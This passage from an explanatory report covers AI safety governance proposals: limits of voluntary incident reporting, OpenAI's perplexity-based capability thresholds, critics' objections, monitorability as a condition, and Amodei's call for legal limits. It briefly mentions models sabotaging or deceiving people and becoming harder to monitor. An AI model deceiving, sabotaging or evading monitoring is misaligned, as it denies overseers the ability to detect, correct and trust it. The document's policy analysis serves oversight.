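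Reporting has two other limits. The agencies encourage organisations to share details of incidents and near misses with the government but don't require it beyond existing legal duties, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. And people can report only what they notice, so a long period without reports would be more reassuring about cyberattacks than about sabotage.

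### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that leading developers adopt common limits. The proposal would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though this limit could rise as safety methods improve. It would also require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

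OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki published these scores for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The second column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

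| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Major new abilities, of unknown kinds |

The best argument for this measure is that it doesn't require guessing which ability will be dangerous. Nobody knew in advance what models would be able to do at each score, and the next important ability may be one that no company tests for. A general limit would still apply, so it could cover dangers that don't fit any one domain.

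But perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal.

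Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Other developers can't simply run their models on OpenAI's private code, so they would need a shared set of texts that no model had seen in training.

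Like computing power, perplexity would work best as a first filter, because it can't show whether a model deceives people, what the model has access to or whom it might help.

The condition for passing a threshold is the more promising part of the proposal. OpenAI suggests basing the first condition on *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. This would make further progress depend on a safeguard that matters for sabotage and deception as well as weapons. But OpenAI hasn't named the first limit, said how it would measure monitorability or set a date.

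A shared limit could reduce the pressure to weaken promises, since a company that kept to it wouldn't fall behind others that also did. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. But the same problem would remain if the members could change the limit whenever they all found it inconvenient.

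Amodei's proposals, published the same day, rely more on the law. He called for governments to block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

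Legal limits would be harder for a company to rewrite, and outside evaluators could challenge its estimates of what a model can do. Pre-release test scores can't replace watching how a model behaves in real work, and the waiting period would give people time to do that before they trusted the model to help build the next one.
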